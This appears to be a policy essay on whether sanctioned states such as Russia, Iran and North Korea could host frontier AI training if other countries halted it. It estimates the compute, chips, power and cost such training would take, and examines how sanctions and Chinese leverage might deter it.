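# Russia, Iran and North Korea as havens for frontier AI development

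## What would it mean for a sanctioned state to shelter an AI project?

An AI haven is a state that lets an artificial intelligence project continue work that other governments have halted or restricted. The host state is the state where the project operates. No AI haven exists today, because no law, order or treaty yet stops AI training above a set scale across the leading countries. Researchers have drafted treaties that would do so, but such treaties have to account for states that stay outside them. Russia, Iran and North Korea are among the first to consider. All three are under heavy sanctions and at odds with the United States, whose consent any serious halt would need. Iran and North Korea have also run nuclear programmes against the orders of the UN Security Council.

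Developers make an AI model by training it, which means using computers to adjust billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Whoever has the weights can run the model or train it further. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in it, and call the computing power that carries them out compute. Because chips differ, they often measure compute in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single H100 chip, made by the American company Nvidia. Frontier training means training a model at or near the largest scale and highest capability of its time, so the threshold rises every year.

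### Relocation, inheritance and holding out

Most people picture relocation. For example, the United States forbids training above some scale, and a group of researchers with money moves to Moscow. They bring skill and perhaps code or model weights, and the host offers land, electricity and protection from foreign courts. The project would still need a source of chips and people willing to move. A company that left home to escape regulation or nationalisation would also be putting its most valuable asset within reach of a state that could seize it as soon as it became useful, and outside courts could do little about it.

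Inheritance requires less from everyone involved because the host continues from a model that somebody else made. The model might be open-weight, meaning anyone may download its weights, and a later halt cannot recover a copy already stored in Tehran. A friendly government or a departing employee might also hand over weights that were never public. The host still needs chips and people who can train the model further, but it avoids much of the expense of starting from scratch.

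A state can also be a holdout, whose own laboratories continue while others stop. No people or equipment have to cross a border, and the government only has to decline to sign the agreement to stop. Its laboratories may be slow and poorly equipped, but they gain on the leaders for as long as the leaders' work is stopped.

The cases call for different evidence and countermeasures. Travel bans and employment law could hinder a relocation but not a holdout. Better security around weights guards against an inheritance by theft or gift, but does not affect models that are already public. Chip controls are relevant to all three cases. In practice the cases would probably overlap. A domestic laboratory that starts from a foreign open-weight model and hires a few recruits from abroad seems more likely than the relocation of an entire large company.

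### Why the question arises now

A government order against a particular AI model was hypothetical until 12 June 2026, when Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, received one. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States and including its own employees, from two models. Fable 5 was open to the general public, and Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, available only to selected users. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers the same day.

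The US government used export controls, which ban the sale of goods, software or services to particular countries or buyers, or require a license for it. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known US use of such powers against a particular frontier model. Officials feared that hostile users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen was narrow and that other public models could find the same software flaws without that technique.

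Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, then lifted the controls, and both models were back online by 1 July. Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release.

Other companies noticed the order. Ten days earlier, on 2 June, the president had signed an executive order that expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, and the wider launch waited for official approval in July. This sequence comes from Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, an advocacy group hostile to the administration.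 "Licensing system" is his interpretation, but the dates support much of it. By October the government had not published its framework for frontier models. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed among the unknowns which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments.

The June order restricted who could use two finished models but left Anthropic free to train new ones. It still matters for relocation because it showed that the US government can close a leading model within hours and that foreign researchers, some of whom have other countries to go to, can lose access to their own work overnight. The same powers also make leaving harder. If giving a foreign colleague access to a model counts as an export, then so does carrying its weights to Moscow, and a team that left with a model under such an order would be breaking US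 law.

The only invitation to come out of the episode was from a friendly country. Knudsen (2026), in *USA åpner opp for Anthropic igjen*, reported for the Norwegian technology site Digi.no that Austrian politicians had written to the EU asking it to offer Anthropic a "new home", though he doubted how realistic the idea was. A laboratory that only dislikes American rules could try Austria and many other countries before North Korea. Sanctioned states become attractive only if a halt on frontier AI development applies nearly everywhere else.

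Interest in such a halt has grown inside the laboratories. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released, and that the debate now includes whether to train new models at all. Some insiders think the control problems are fixable, while others want training to stop. The sources are anonymous, so it is hard to tell how large either group is. But public statements also show interest in restraint. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has endorsed his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Anthropic has said that it may slow down or hold back even if this harms its own interests.

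No laboratory is known to be planning a move to Russia, Iran or North Korea. Staff who want training to stop are the least likely to continue it elsewhere, so anyone who emigrated because of a halt would come from among those who thought it a mistake. There is no reporting on how many of them would move to a sanctioned state to continue their work.

### A draft treaty and the states outside it

The most detailed proposal for a halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute, an American non-profit, holds that AI far more capable than people would probably lead to human extinction if built with present methods. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that other states would join over time. Scher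 and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The coalition must approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and smaller runs are unrestricted. To enforce these limits, members would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and keep any group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents at monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

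An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and real runs achieve perhaps 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 16 H100s, the largest group permitted without monitoring, would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the monitored range begins, and about five years to reach 10^24, where the outright ban begins. A cluster of 300 would reach the ban threshold in a little over three months. At the draft's price, those chips cost around $9 million.

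That is a small sum for a state, even a poor one, so a haven could break the rules of such a treaty long before it approached the frontier, where the largest runs use more than a hundred times as much compute. Competing with the laboratories that the halt had stopped would be much harder for the host than defying the halt.

Some existing models also exceed the ban's limit on training compute. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Both are open-weight, so a state outside the treaty can already have models trained with more compute than the treaty would let its members use.

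The fixed threshold would matter less as methods improve. On the draft's estimate, the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. After two years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would do what once took 9 × 10^24, more than either of those models used. The draft therefore restricts research into AI algorithms as well as training. Its proposers think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for governments to track through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. A host state outside the agreement would not have to let anyone interview its researchers.

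The draft aims its nonproliferation measures mainly at states that have not joined. Members would start with export controls on AI chips and the equipment that makes them. If those failed, they could apply diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and then disrupt the project by other means. Scher and colleagues consider countries outside the agreement and secret state projects within member countries the two main threats to it. They also roughly estimate how long a partial halt would last. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China stopped together but enforced nothing on the rest of the world, the next closest developer would take their place, probably within a couple of years. They do not name that developer, but it seems more likely to be in France or South Korea than in Russia, Iran or North Korea. Both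 France and South Korea would be under strong pressure to sign.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a workshop paper from July, discusses how a halt to frontier AI development should end. It assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed an agreement, but that some states with "much less but non-negligible" ability to develop frontier AI may have stayed out. Finke thinks it more likely that every state able to house frontier work would sign, but he makes this assumption to test whether an agreement could survive without them all. He doesn't name any holdouts, but Russia, Iran and North Korea are not among his assumed signatories.

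Finke's discussion of withdrawal shows how a haven could do damage without ever taking the lead. Many treaties let a party withdraw, and some, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, require it to state the extraordinary events behind its decision. Finke's representative example of such an event for an AI treaty is a non-signatory, until then well behind, that acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts to build the site. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so he recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, which would give the signatories time to leave and stay ahead. A credible building site in a holdout state might then be enough to end the halt. How credible it would have to be depends on how well the signatories can see what is being built. The four-month figure also assumes that they have no reliable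 way to predict or prevent an outsider's growth in compute.

### What sanctions already forbid

Much of the draft treaty's first line of defence already applies to these three states, for other reasons. The table lists the main rules as of the end of 2025. "US persons" are American citizens and permanent residents anywhere, companies organised under US law, and anyone in the United States.

| Host state | United States | European Union | United Nations |
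|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Chips: licence required, refusal the norm, including for many foreign-made chips that depend on US technology. Cloud: bans on IT consulting and on cloud services for business and design software. US persons: no new investment | Chips: ban on advanced and dual-use electronics. Services: bans on IT consulting and, since October 2025, on AI and high-performance computing services | None; Russia holds a veto in the Security Council |
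| Iran | Near-total embargo on goods, technology and services by US persons, covering chips, cloud and paid work; exceptions for personal communication tools | Ban on most nuclear, missile and dual-use goods, restored in September 2025; no general ban on cloud services | Nuclear, missile and arms restrictions, restored in September 2025; no general ban on chips or cloud services |
| North Korea | Near-total embargo on goods, technology and services by US persons, covering chips, cloud and paid work | Bans on dual-use goods, most machinery and electronics, and computer services | Ban on machinery and electronics, including computers and chips; bans on joint ventures and most scientific cooperation |

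American sanctions on Iran and North Korea ban dealings in general and then allow exceptions, so an American engineer who took any job at an AI laboratory in Tehran would be breaking the law. The sanctions on Russia ban only specified goods, services and partners. Some dealings with Russian firms that are on no sanctions list are therefore still legal, though an AI project would probably fall under the bans on IT services or new investment.

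In all three cases, the United States can also use secondary sanctions to penalise firms in third countries for dealing with a sanctioned party. This threat often deters a bank in Dubai or a distributor in Hong Kong from taking the business. Traders who take it anyway supply grey-market chips, which reach a sanctioned buyer through intermediaries in violation of the exporter's rules.

Of the three states, North Korea is the only one for which the UN bans chips outright. Security Council Resolution 2397, from 2017, forbids supplying it with anything in the two chapters of the international customs code that cover machinery and electrical equipment, including computers and integrated circuits. UN member states also may not give North Koreans work permits, and had until December 2019 to send home those earning money on their territory, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's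 *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025). The team, a group of eleven governments including the United States, Japan and South Korea, still found North Korean IT workers in at least eight countries, with between 1,000 and 1,500 of them in China.

UN sanctions on Iran returned on 28 September 2025. The Security Council had lifted them after the 2015 nuclear deal, on terms that let a party to the deal restore them if Iran broke it, and Britain, France and Germany used that clause. On paper the sanctions bind every UN member, but Russia and China, both permanent members of the Security Council, rejected their return from the start as having no legal force. China is also the country that the draft treaty would make joint leader of the effort to keep chips away from states like Iran.

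## How much hardware, power and money does frontier training take?

How much the chip bans matter depends on how many chips a haven would need. Two formulas give a rough answer. One estimates the size of a training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text or other data that the model learns from. For each token, the chips do about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), then about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and only these active parameters count towards the number of operations.

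The other formula turns compute into time:

training time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. They lose the rest mainly while waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

Regulators use much the same arithmetic. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI models cover both an architecture-based and a hardware-based method, and PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports worked examples. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, matching the formula. Another model took 370,000 H100-hours, which the Commission converts to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, implying utilisation of about 50 per cent.

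The table shows what a 90-day run on H100s would take. At the same assumed peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and 40 per cent utilisation, one chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in that time. Each chip costs $31,000 and draws between 1.4 and 2.1 kW, including its share of the cooling.

| Training run | H100s | Power | Chips alone | Whole site | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 0.45–0.67 MW | $10 million | $18 million | DeepSeek-R1 took four times as much compute |
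| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5–6.7 MW | $100 million | $180 million | GPT-4 (2023) took about twice as much |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 45–67 MW | $1 billion | $1.8 billion | Grok 4 (2025) took about five times as much |
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | 450–670 MW | $10 billion | $18 billion | The largest models of 2026, by outside estimates |

### How good are the assumptions?

Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a university specification page, lists the chip's peak speed as 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second for 16-bit numbers. That speed requires "sparsity", a shortcut that ordinary training does not use. Without it, the peak is half that, or just under 10^15.

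Sixteen-bit arithmetic is a cautious choice, however. The H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI chips, data centres and models, states in its *Methodology* that most frontier training runs use them, as far as it knows. A team using 8-bit numbers would need about 160,000 H100s for the largest run in the table instead of 320,000. Training is harder to keep stable with less precise numbers, so it takes skill to reduce the number of chips this way.

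Utilisation could easily be below 40 per cent. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15 to 35 per cent for the main stage of training at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. They chose a low range because they assume the companies used H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with the same peak speed but slower memory and slower links between chips. At 20 per cent utilisation, training would take twice as many chips as the table shows.

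An estimate of 1.4 kW per chip is optimistic. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov (2026) counts 150 MW for 100,000 H100s, or 1.5 kW each before cooling. To cover cooling and other losses at peak load, Epoch AI multiplies by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and by 1.4 for everyone else. A haven is in the second group, so it should plan for 2.1 kW per chip. 1.4 kW is possible only if cooling is efficient and the chips rarely run at full power.

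The chip price, about $31,000 per H100, comes from Scher and colleagues' figure for 16 H100s. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives $34,000 at the chip's release in 2022. Both prices are for legal buyers and exclude the servers, network, building and power equipment, so the table has a separate column for the whole site. Epoch AI's cost model puts a data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, or about $57,000 for each H100 at 1.5 kW.

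OpenAI and Anthropic avoid paying such sums up front by renting most of their chips. Denain and Wu put the rent at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour, so 320,000 chips for 90 days would cost between $1 billion and $2.1 billion. A haven that nobody will rent to has to pay the full purchase price, roughly ten times as much, before it can start, though it keeps the chips afterwards.

Newer chips need less power and money for the same compute. The Colossus 2 site in Memphis, Tennessee, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents on 946 MW, at a capital cost of $35.8 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). That is 0.85 kW and $32,000 per H100-equivalent, including the building. A state that can obtain only older chips would need nearly twice as much electricity and money for the same compute.

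### Where is the frontier in late 2026?

Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), had the largest training run that anyone has estimated with much confidence. Epoch AI puts it at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the largest models of 2026 have probably used far more compute than Grok 4.

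Estimates of the compute used in the largest recent training runs are guesses, because developers do not publish the figures. A leading laboratory had 1 to 2 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2025, and Nesov supposes that it could spare 300 MW for one run. That would power 200,000 H100s, which at 40 per cent utilisation on 8-bit numbers would do about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in three months. He thinks Anthropic's Mythos 5 is probably a model of this size. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) quotes a similar guess for Mythos, around 10^27 FLOP, from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt also reasoned from Anthropic's total supply of compute, so the agreement between the two guesses is weaker support than it looks. Either could be wrong by a factor of two or three. Nesov expects about 6 × 10^27 FLOP for 2027.

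The buildings are easier to measure, since satellites can photograph their cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with about 1,037 MW for its computing equipment. Colossus 2 is second, followed by OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Three companies share Colossus 2, but if all of it worked on one training run of 10^27 FLOP, the run would take under four weeks on the table's assumptions, or about two weeks with 8-bit numbers.

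These sites are also very new. In September 2024 the largest single site had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since around then. If the leaders kept building, a haven that planned a site to match today's largest would be far behind by the time it opened.

### What the final run leaves out

Before the training run that produces a finished model, developers test methods on smaller models, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu found that final runs took less than a quarter of spending on research compute at three companies with very different budgets. The share was 9.6 per cent at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute that year, while the two Chinese companies spent $216 million and $141 million over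 twelve months.

If a haven owned just enough chips to complete the final run in 90 days, the whole programme would take about 13 months on those chips at MiniMax's ratio, and more than two and a half years at OpenAI's.

In theory, a follower needs fewer experiments because it can copy what works. MiniMax fits that idea, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai doesn't fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies with wide error margins, so anyone planning a haven has no firm basis for expecting to need fewer experiments.

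A haven that skipped the experiments would also risk getting a mediocre model, even with all the right hardware. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any model before it, yet did not seem markedly better than smaller rivals. Some people suspect it lacked those rivals' improvements in method.

Reinforcement learning makes training take longer. In this stage, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Chips spend much of the stage generating attempts, which uses them inefficiently, and Denain and Wu assume utilisation of at most 20 per cent. If a developer does a fifth of a run's operations this way at 10 per cent utilisation and the rest at 40 per cent, that fifth takes as long as the other four-fifths.

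The chips also have to work as one machine. They exchange results constantly during a large training run, and a slow link leaves thousands of them idle. This makes 32,000 chips in one hall with a fast network much more useful than the same number spread over 50 basements. The networking equipment is expensive, and much of it falls under the same export controls as the chips.

Failed jobs and debugging use up chip time at every site, but a sanctioned site also needs a stock of spares because it can't return broken servers to the supplier as a normal customer can. If one chip in 20 failed each year, a site with 320,000 chips would need 16,000 replacements, half as many chips as the 10^26 run in the table requires.

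### Why Europe could not take in Anthropic

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic 1.2 million, and notes that the two companies own very little of that hardware. If Anthropic moved abroad, it would therefore have to leave behind most of the computers it uses.

In early 2026, after the US defence secretary announced that he would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, some Europeans suggested that the company should move to Europe. *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, by the AI policy writer Anton Leicht, argued against the idea in March, mainly because frontier developers are "fairly thin wrappers around available compute". Anthropic had about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming online at a single 2.2 GW campus, plus capacity from Google and a separate $50 billion data-centre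 deal. The public supercomputers in the EU's EuroHPC network had roughly 57,000 AI chips in total, and the planned European "gigafactories" would not open before 2028.

He also doubted that Anthropic could leave and keep using its American chips remotely, since Washington could put both remote access and chip shipments under export controls. His other argument was about capital. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and hoped to do so before OpenAI, and a move would have meant starting again on a smaller stock exchange. The sums involved have since grown. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's computing bill came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026.

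Comparing one company's total with Europe's public computers leaves out Europe's private data centres, but including them does not make the plan workable. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, finds that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to hold less compute than New Carlisle. The EU had less than 5 per cent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, against about 75 per cent for the United States.

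Europe managed only this much even though it could buy nearly any chip on the market, had rich investors and was on good terms with every important supplier. Russia, Iran and North Korea have none of those advantages, so moving all of a company like Anthropic, at its present size, to any of them seems impossible.

Europe is a less useful guide to how fast weaker hosts could build, because much of its delay comes from permits and queues for the electricity grid. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that getting from approval to running chips takes 42 months in Germany, 24 in the United States and 22 in the United Arab Emirates. A government that can overrule local objections and put a data centre ahead of factories in the grid queue may well build faster than Germany, but it would still need to obtain the chips.

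### What changes if the rivals have stopped

Leicht's argument explicitly assumes that Anthropic wants to keep up with its American competitors. If a halt stopped those competitors, a developer in a haven would not need a million chips this year or an early share sale. It could also stop serving customers, which took up about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, but it would lose the revenue from them.

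Above all, a haven can train for longer under a halt. In a race, a very long run is a mistake, because a competitor who starts later with better chips and methods will finish first with a better model. Epoch AI estimates that this makes runs of more than about nine months not worth doing. Under a halt, a haven could do 10^27 FLOP on 32,000 H100s in 900 days, or in about half that time with 8-bit numbers. The longer run reduces the site's cost to roughly $1.8 billion and its power needs to 45 to 67 MW. If the race were still on, the compute used for frontier training would have grown about fiftyfold in those 900 days at its recent pace.

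A haven can make up for having fewer chips by training for longer, but only up to a point. With 3,200 chips, the same run would take 25 years. Even with 32,000, a programme that used as large a share of its computing for experiments as MiniMax's would take about 11 years, or more than five with 8-bit numbers, so the haven would have to copy known methods and do little research of its own. Its chips would also wear out in the meantime. The halted laboratories would still have their staff and probably most of their hardware, and could start again if their governments let them.

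Training with 10^27 FLOP would only let the haven match models that already existed in 2026. That might be bad enough if a halt came because those models were thought to be close to dangerous. The 32,000 chips would need another 25 years to reach ten times that much compute, though better methods might allow the same progress with less.

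## Do these states have nothing left to lose?

A halt would make even a slow project worthwhile, but the project would need a government willing to protect it for years. Threats are the usual way to discourage a government, but there is an argument that they would fail against Russia, Iran and North Korea. Pressure deters a state only if there are penalties left to impose or relief left to grant. These three already face most of the available penalties, so threatening them with more over AI would have little effect.

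The argument is easier to test as a rough condition. A state turns the project away if

(p₁ − p₀) × L > V

V is what hosting is worth to the state. L is the loss from punishment, including any relief the state would forgo. p₁ is the chance of that loss if it hosts the project, and p₀ is the chance if it refuses.

A state with "nothing left to lose" has a small L, but threats also fail when L is large and p₀ is close to p₁, because a state that expects to suffer either way gains nothing by refusing. Bigger penalties would help when L is small, but when p₀ is high the state needs a believable promise that it will be left alone if it behaves. Most research treats sanctions as bargaining, in which each side acts partly on how it expects the other to react (Morgan and Kobayashi, *Talking to the Hand*). On that view, the promise matters as much as the threat.

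### What research on sanctions supports

The first step of the argument is roughly right about persuasion, but some pressure works without persuading anyone. Export controls make chips scarcer and more expensive regardless of what the buyer has left to lose. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that Russia's total imports of "high priority" goods, those most useful to its arms industry, had fallen even though China replaced much of what the West stopped selling. Research from the Bank of Finland, reported by Fortune (2025), found a markup of about 40 per cent on sanctioned products relative to other goods.

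The second step is mistaken because the bans, however wide in law, have not ended all trade. All three states still depend partly on trade that the bans were meant to stop or that third countries never agreed to ban. They could lose this trade, so L is large for all three, though countries other than the United States control much of it.

The political scientist Daniel Drezner has done the best-known work on the third step. *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner, 1998) uses a simple game-theoretic model in which both sides weigh the immediate cost of sanctions against the disputes they expect to have later. A target that expects many more disputes with the same opponent loses more than the issue at stake if it concedes now, because the concession strengthens the opponent for the next round and invites more demands. The same expectation makes the opponent quicker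 to impose sanctions. *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner, 1999) tested the idea with statistics and case studies and found that countries often sanction their adversaries but rarely win much from them, though they can win large concessions from allies, whom they rarely sanction.

Korea, one of his cases, shows the pattern. In the mid-1970s the United States, which guaranteed South Korea's security, pressured it into giving up a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. North Korea, by contrast, froze its plutonium programme in 1994 in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. That deal collapsed within a decade, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

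Drezner's explanation and the "nothing left to lose" argument both imply that threats against these states will mostly fail, but they have different implications for offers of relief. If the states have run out of things to lose, relief should be very attractive to them, and the United States could gain their cooperation by offering it. If, as Drezner argues, they resist because they expect the conflict to go on, they will place less value on relief too, since the other side can take it back. The 1994 deal gives some support to each view.

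Threats over AI might do better than this record, for two reasons. First, researchers mostly study sanctions that governments imposed after a threat had failed. Threats that worked leave much less evidence. Officials from the Obama administration later argued, for example, that the threat to cut all Russian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging system for international payments, kept Russia from going further into Ukraine after 2014. Nobody can verify this, and the threat did not prevent the invasion of 2022. Second, most sanctions demand that a state give up something it already has. Refusing a project that hasn't arrived is less expensive and less humiliating than dismantling one.

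A larger coalition would not necessarily make the threat stronger. Drezner, in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, noted that repeated statistical tests had found either no link between international cooperation and successful sanctions or a negative one. He attributed this to weak enforcement, with members of a loose coalition resuming trade with the target unless an international organisation enforces their commitments. A treaty to halt AI would presumably create such an organisation. Its influence over Russia, Iran and North Korea would then depend on whichever member trades with them most.

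### What each state could still lose

Russia has the most to gain from sanctions relief. The 28-point peace plan that surfaced in late 2025 provided for lifting sanctions in stages and case by case, and Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* describes relief as a critically important aim for the Kremlin. The war is still going on a year later. Presidents Trump and Putin met alone for about 40 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. *Trump, Putin, and Xi Hold Historic Trilateral Summit on APEC Sidelines* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that, according to the Kremlin, they talked mostly about Ukraine.

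As long as that bargain is open, an AI haven in Russia would put it at risk. But Washington would have trouble using the same sanctions relief both to settle the war in Ukraine and to keep AI projects out of Russia. If Moscow believes that sanctions will stay until it gives way on Ukraine, it gains nothing by turning away an AI project. If it settles over Ukraine and the United States then withholds relief over AI, it will conclude that there will always be another demand. The threat of losing relief would deter Russia best after a peace deal, once it had begun to benefit from that relief.

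Iran's difficulty is p₀, because an Iranian official has little reason to believe that turning away an AI laboratory would make the country safer. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran two days before a planned round of nuclear talks with the United States, and American bombers joined in nine days later. In November 2026, DeCamp reported that there was still no end in sight to a war between the United States and Iran. But the government has a lot to gain from a settlement, since it will need money and imported equipment to rebuild, and buyers for its oil. Before the war China bought around nine-tenths of Iran's oil exports. A peace agreement could include a promise not to host frontier training, and Iran would lose little by making it because it hosts none now.

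Of the three states, North Korea has the least to fear from Washington, because it has nuclear weapons and has never had American trade to lose. But even Kim Jong Un has wanted relief from sanctions. In Hanoi in 2019 he offered to close the Yongbyon nuclear site if the UN lifted its main economic sanctions of the previous three years, but the talks ended without a deal. Since then he has found support elsewhere. More than nine-tenths of North Korea's recorded trade is with China. Russia has provided oil, food and military help in return for shells and soldiers. In 2024 it also signed a mutual defence treaty with North Korea and vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that investigated sanctions violations.

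This makes North Korea safer from American pressure and gives it more to lose in its relations with other countries. Moscow would probably object less than Beijing to an AI project in North Korea, particularly if Russia had also stayed outside the treaty. The question is then whether Beijing would be willing to act against Pyongyang or Moscow.

### Has the leverage moved to Beijing?

The most quoted figure for Russia's dependence comes from a Bloomberg report of 1 May 2026. The Moscow Times' *China Now Supplies 90% of Russia’s Sanctioned Tech Imports* (2026) relays Bloomberg's finding that Russia obtained about 90 per cent of its sanctioned technology through China, up from roughly 80 per cent a year earlier. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous people familiar with official statistics, and Kyiv Post's *China Becomes Main Gateway for Russia’s Sanctioned Tech Imports* notes that they gave no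 breakdown by type of technology. The figure therefore doesn't show how many AI chips, if any, are involved.

Russia has also probably depended on China to about this extent for three years. The Carnegie Endowment's measure, which covers a different list of goods, rose from 32 per cent in 2021 to 89 per cent in 2023. The rise since then may partly reflect differences in what the sources counted. Some of the goods are Western products that Chinese traders resell, so Beijing would have to police those traders to stop the sales.

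Estimates of China's share of all Russian imports vary widely. Russia's Gaidar Institute puts it at 36 per cent in 2025, Fortune at 50 per cent, and *China's Support for Russia* (Deryugina and Shepotylo, 2026) at close to 60. The last is a policy brief that urges Europe to put pressure on Beijing, so Deryugina and Shepotylo have some reason to prefer a high number. All three sources show a lopsided relationship, though, as only about 3 per cent of China's exports go to Russia. When trade between the two countries fell in 2025, Reuters reported that Putin planned to ask Xi Jinping not to let it fall further.

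Chinese sellers have already profited from this position. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) report in *Russia Pays China a Growing Premium for War-Critical Technology* that the premium Russia pays for critical goods from China has grown along with China's share of those goods. That is evidence of bargaining power, but sellers can charge more even if the Chinese government wants nothing from Moscow.

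The best recent evidence of the Chinese government's own behaviour is its export controls on drone parts. On 18 November 2026, the day Putin arrived in Shenzhen, China began to require export licences for certain drone engines, motors, speed controllers and radio modules. Some of the engines go into the Shahed attack drones that Russia assembles in Tatarstan, according to The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026). Ukraine's sanctions commissioner thanked China but said that some critical parts were still exempt. It is too early to know how many licence applications China will turn down. But without joining anyone's sanctions, China has restricted goods that its partner Russia needs for a war, and it could do the same with AI chips.

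North Korea's nuclear programme is the main reason to doubt that Chinese pressure would stop a host state from developing frontier AI. China was North Korea's economic lifeline throughout the programme and voted for repeated UN sanctions from 2006 to 2017, but North Korea still carried out six nuclear tests. Cutting off food and fuel might have stopped the programme, but it might also have brought down the North Korean government, which Beijing wanted even less than a nuclear North Korea. Chips are easier to withhold, because doing so would not cause starvation or bring down the host's government. For AI, China's ability to withhold chips therefore matters more than its ability to punish the host, at least until the host has the hardware.

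Beijing's willingness to use that power would depend on whether China had joined the halt. If it had not, a project seeking a haven would go to China for its chips and engineers, and Russia, Iran and North Korea would hardly matter. If it had joined, it would have stopped its own laboratories and would have good reason to be angry at a Russian one that carried on. Thorbecke (2026) also gives a domestic motive in *The AI arms race has a new front*, arguing that a party so concerned with control has little incentive to let autonomous machines threaten its grip. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September, lists loss of control among the risks.

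China could sign the treaty and still tolerate a site in Russia as insurance in case the treaty collapses. It could then get the results of forbidden work while appearing to comply. From outside, this would look much like weak customs enforcement. The United States and Europe would then have to press China itself. Europe at least has the means, since China sold the EU about $560 billion of goods in 2025, by Deryugina and Shepotylo's count. But European governments have so far avoided major sanctions on China over the war in Ukraine because they fear retaliation.

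### What Trump and Xi have agreed about AI

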